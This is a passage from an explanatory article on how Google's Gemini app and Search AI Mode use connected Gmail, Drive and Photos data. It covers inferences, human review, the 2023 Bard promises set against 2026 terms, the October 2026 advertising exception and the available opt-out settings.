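Inferences can be as sensitive as the e-mails they come from. "The user is having fertility treatment" may reveal more than an appointment confirmation that gives only a doctor's name and a time. How much the filtering protects people depends on whether it catches inferences like this as well as names and addresses. Google doesn't say how often the filtering misses such inferences.

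### What human reviewers see

Human reviewers, some of whom work for outside companies, read a sample of Gemini chats. They judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to these companies, but an e-mail in a chat can still identify someone if it contains their name and address.

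The arrangement for Search is similar. In April 2026, Google said on its help page that reviewers see some of the data AI Mode processes, including summaries and excerpts of e-mails. They also see summaries of a user's Photos library and inferences drawn from it, but they see the photos themselves only if the user sends feedback or Google is dealing with abuse or harm.

On the same page, Google asked people not to connect apps containing personal or confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. This advice is hard to follow with Gmail, because the connection covers the whole inbox and almost every inbox contains such information.

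### The promises of 2023

Google made much simpler promises when it launched Bard Extensions. Pinsky wrote that human reviewers would not see content from Gmail, Docs and Drive, and that Google would not use it to train the Bard model or let Bard use it to show ads.

| Use of Gmail and Drive content | Bard Extensions, September 2023 | Gemini app, 2026 | AI Mode and other Search services, late 2026 |
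|---|---|---|---|
| Training | No | Summaries, excerpts and inferences, sometimes a whole e-mail | The same |
| Human review | No | Some chats, which can include data from connected apps | Some of the data that AI Mode processes |
| Personalized ads | No | No, according to Google | Possible since October |

Personal Intelligence required a new opt-in, so Google did not automatically apply the new terms to people who had connected Gmail to Bard. But people who remember the three 2023 promises may not realise that opting in means giving up two of them in the Gemini app and possibly all three in Search.

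### The advertising change of October 2026

In 2017, after lawsuits and criticism from privacy advocates, Google stopped scanning free Gmail accounts to choose ads, according to TechSpot's *Google's privacy policy now has a loophole for using your Gmail* (2026). In July 2026, Google still stated in its privacy policy, without exceptions, that it did not show personalized ads based on content from Drive, Gmail or Photos.

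Under the version that took effect on 16 October, the rule no longer protects users who "choose to make data from these services available" to another Google service with personalized ads. *Blink and you missed it* (Ghedin, 2026) quotes both the old and new sentences.

Ghedin takes this to mean that anything a user shares with Gemini or AI Mode could influence ads. The exception alone could support that reading, but Google also added a more specific sentence. *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (2026) compares the two versions and describes the addition: users may let Search or Gemini Apps access data from Photos, Gmail and Drive, and Search may process some of it to personalize content, including ads. The sentence mentions only Search in connection with ads, although it covers access by both products.

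In August, Google also said that chats in Gemini Apps "are not being used to show you ads" and promised to tell users clearly if that changed. After the October change, Shah (2026) reported in *Don't want Google using your Gmail or Photos info for ads?* that Google still didn't use Gemini's data to show ads. The change therefore probably covers AI Mode and the other Search services, but not currently the Gemini app.

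However, the separation is not complete. If a user adds a product to their Google shopping cart from Gemini, Google saves the cart and order data to Wallet, where it can affect ads, depending on the user's settings. AI Mode's planned connection to the Gemini app could also make it harder to keep the two products separate. The exception refers to any Google service with personalized ads, so it could cover the Gemini app if Google introduced such ads there.

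### How an e-mail can influence an ad

In an example from Google, a user asks about a hotel they recently booked, and Search uses details from the booking e-mail to suggest things to do nearby. Search could then also show an ad for a boat tour in the same city.

Google says it won't base ads directly on a user's inbox or Photos library. But *The ad exception* reports that, according to Google's help page, Search may tailor its answers using summaries, excerpts and inferences from both, and Google may also use this information to show ads. An ad can therefore reflect a booking in someone's inbox even though Google didn't scan the inbox to choose the ad. Google also says that advertisers can't access the data and that it doesn't personalize ads using sensitive categories such as race, religion, sexual orientation or health.

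TechSpot reported in October that Google had begun testing ads in AI Mode for people using Personal Intelligence. In March, Google had said that these users would not see ads there for the time being, though it expected to introduce them later.

Users who object can disconnect Workspace and Photos from Search under "Connected Content Apps" in their Google Account. Shah notes that they then lose personalized answers in AI Mode but can still use Gmail and Photos in the Gemini app. Google can keep using previously saved data for ads until the user deletes it from Search Services History. Turning off ad personalization in My Ad Center, Google's page for ad settings, is probably the better choice for people who want to keep AI Mode's personalized answers.

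When users connect Gmail to Search, Google also lets Maps, Shopping, News, Flights, Hotels, Translate and the Discover feed access it. Users can't give access to AI Mode alone.

### Does it matter that Google already has the data?

Woodward argues that because the data "already lives at Google securely", users don't have to send sensitive information elsewhere to get personalized answers. This is an advantage over copying an inbox into another company's chatbot, since users don't have to trust a second company to protect it. The argument has weakened slightly since January, because Wallet can now bring in details of accounts at other financial companies. Some of the reviewers also work for outside firms.

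Critics are more concerned about what Google can learn by combining the data. MindLounge's *When AI reads your email* (2026) argues that these conclusions matter more than the e-mails themselves. Suppose someone has a calendar entry for "Dr Patel, 10 a.m.", a photo taken outside a hospital and a search for a drug. Each has many possible explanations, but together they might reveal an illness that the person has never written about. Gemini identifies a family's minivan in much the same way, by connecting an invoice with a photo.

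Google is right that Personal Intelligence needn't expose a user's data to another company. But this doesn't address the critics' point, because Google may now hold a conclusion it didn't have before. Google describes creating insights about users, their relationships and the people in their world. If an insight is wrong, the user may never see it and so may be unable to correct it.

Sood (2026), in *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos*, points out that people who are happy for Google to use their information to answer a question may not want it used to choose ads. Google replies that connecting apps is entirely optional. That defence is weaker for people who connected Gmail to AI Mode before October, when the old rule on ads still applied, than for those who connect it now, because the new exception covers the earlier users too unless they disconnect. Android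 Police had already warned in January that Google's policies could change, according to WrittenlyHub's *Google AI Mode Can Now Read Your Gmail, Photos, and Search History*.

Only the account holder can disconnect apps from Gemini. Google acknowledges in its privacy notice that it processes other people's personal data when a user asks Gemini to retrieve something from Workspace or Photos. A friend who emails the user about her divorce has not agreed to let Gemini draw conclusions from her message, and she has no setting to prevent this.
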